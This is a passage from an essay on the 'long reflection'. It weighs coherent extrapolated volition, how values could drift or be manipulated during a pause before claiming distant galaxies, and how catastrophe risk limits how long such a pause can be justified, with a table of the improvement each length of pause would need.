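CEV applies the same idea to everything people want. The AI system would extrapolate by predicting what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, and were closer to the people they would like to be. It would act only where those predicted wishes are "coherent", meaning that they agree. Yudkowsky also described ways a prediction could fail to guide action. Reflecting in slightly different ways might lead the same person to opposite wishes, the wishes might contradict each other, or they might be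 so far from the person's present views that no explanation would make them acceptable.

On this approach, the pause lasts until a trustworthy AI system exists, and humans don't have to do most of the thinking beforehand. Forethought expects that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years. If the simulations were reliable, the long reflection might take very little calendar time.

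The predicted wishes might also conflict, because the arguments against convergence apply to simulated people as well as real ones. A CEV system would then have little to act on. It could extend the pause indefinitely by leaving the galaxies alone, or divide them into shares, which would bring back bargaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would reject the results anyway, because they would see a self who had thought for a million years as an undesirable stranger.

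People who discussed the AI 2040 scenario online suggested a way around that. The AI system would do what the distant future self would do if it were trying to help the person who exists now, rather than carry out the future self's own wishes, and it would act only where many simulated versions gave the same answer. A more modest suggestion was that an AI system should warn people whenever they would certainly later wish it had. This wouldn't determine what to do with a galaxy, but it could stop some people from making bad irreversible claims and could start long before anyone had finished CEV.

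The Plan A team would leave most of the philosophy to AI. One member conceded how hard that may be and wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully. The team hopes that Plan A would give many people years of access to AI systems about as capable as humans, and that some of those people would make progress on the philosophy. This makes the delay before superintelligence more important for values than any delay afterwards.

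It isn't clear how anyone would know that complex values had been specified correctly. Nobody can check a moral conclusion the way a computer checks a proof, line by line. People would sometimes find an AI system's moral answers wrong whether it understood ethics better or worse than they do. Opinions already differ on how far along current systems are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called the choice between the CEV of Claude 3 Opus and that of a typical human "a pretty close call", and leaned towards Claude. This is an informed impression, since nobody can compute either CEV, and in the same post evhub expresses serious worry about future systems.

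An AI system can't credibly declare itself ready. Yudkowsky considered letting one person, the "last judge", look at the result once and veto it, but not change it. Several judges from rival groups would be harder to bribe or fool than one, but they could judge only by values they already had. Forethought asks readers to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. A priest like that with a veto might have blocked much of what people now regard as progress.

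### How values could change during the wait

People's values will change during a long pause even if nobody learns anything. The people alive at the end will probably think their values are better than ours, as most people now think modern values are better than medieval ones. Forethought observes that this judgment is nearly automatic, since modern values shaped the people who make the comparison. The people at the end of the pause would be just as satisfied if propaganda had produced their values, so their approval can't show that the pause worked.

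Change has not always gone in one direction, either. Slavery is now illegal everywhere and women can vote in almost every country, but factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many past victims of injustice won their rights partly by protesting and going on strike, but farmed animals can't do either. Digital minds might be even worse off, because their makers could design them to enjoy serving and never complain, so a pause could last for centuries without anyone being forced to notice them.

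Deliberate manipulation is a further danger. A ban on probes leaves claimants free to compete for followers, which is legal and takes far fewer resources than launching probes. The sect that counts converts could spend the whole pause recruiting, and if a vote at the end decided what happened to the galaxies, the sect might win them without launching a probe. Some ideas could also spread because they are catchy and make believers distrust any argument for leaving. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this among the things that might stop humanity from reaching a very good future even if most people wanted one.

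Fixing everyone's share at the start would stop the sect from gaining resources by winning the final vote, though it could still persuade converts to give it their shares. If groups deliberated separately, some would be protected if one fell for a bad idea. Recording why people changed their minds at each stage would also help later generations distinguish a new argument from a successful advertising campaign. These measures don't require a long pause, and they all get harder to maintain as the pause goes on.

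### How long each end point justifies waiting

The danger of catastrophe limits how long people can afford to wait, because a pause has to improve the future enough to make up for the chance of not surviving it. If the yearly risk is *r* and the pause lasts *T* years, the future afterwards has to be at least

1 / (1 − r)<sup>T</sup>

times as good as the future people would have had without the pause. The table uses the two illustrative risks from the discussion of cosmic delay, and again attributes all of the danger to the pause.

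| Length of pause | Improvement needed at 0.1% a year | Improvement needed at 0.001% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 years | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 2.7 times as good | 1% |
| 10,000 years | 22,000 times as good | 11% |

The possible gain from waiting is limited. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, guesses that if humanity survives this century, the future will on average be less than 10% as good as the best one people could achieve. Starting from exactly 10%, even a perfect result would be only ten times as good. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a pause certain to bring about that result would be worthwhile for up to about 2,300 years. A pause that raised the figure from 10% to 12.5% would be worthwhile for up to about 220 years. MacAskill's guess is very uncertain, but the true figure would have to be far below 10% for a 10,000-year pause to be worthwhile at that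 risk.

Waiting for everyone to agree on values has the weakest support. Neither the voters in Dallas nor the philosophers show that people would ever agree, and a rule requiring consensus could keep the ban in place forever. A short pause to negotiate shares, perhaps lasting years or a few decades, is much easier to defend because the parties could tell when they had finished and because delay might make them harder to satisfy.

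The evidence on training AI systems supports a renewable pause of a few years at a time. Training methods are changing so quickly that a few years could make a large difference, and too little is known about how they generalise to set a final date. The ban on distant claims would remain in force between reviews, and at each review independent examiners would test whether they could still find serious failures. A group with a goal as simple as making crystals might pass early, so the examiners would also need to confirm that its probes would leave other people's shares alone.

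If AI systems can learn to work out what people would want on reflection, the pause should last until people have good reason to trust them, and not much longer. That could still take decades if philosophical competence proves as hard as AI 2040 warns it may be. A pause of many centuries makes sense only if there is something for reflection to discover, humans can find it slowly, AI can't find it sooner, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is already very low.

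Arguably, reflection also doesn't require a pause. If people's considered values would always differ and each person could safely hold a share of resources without deciding how to use it, nobody would need to finish thinking before the first probes left. The shares would have to be secure, and the probes would have to wait reliably for instructions.
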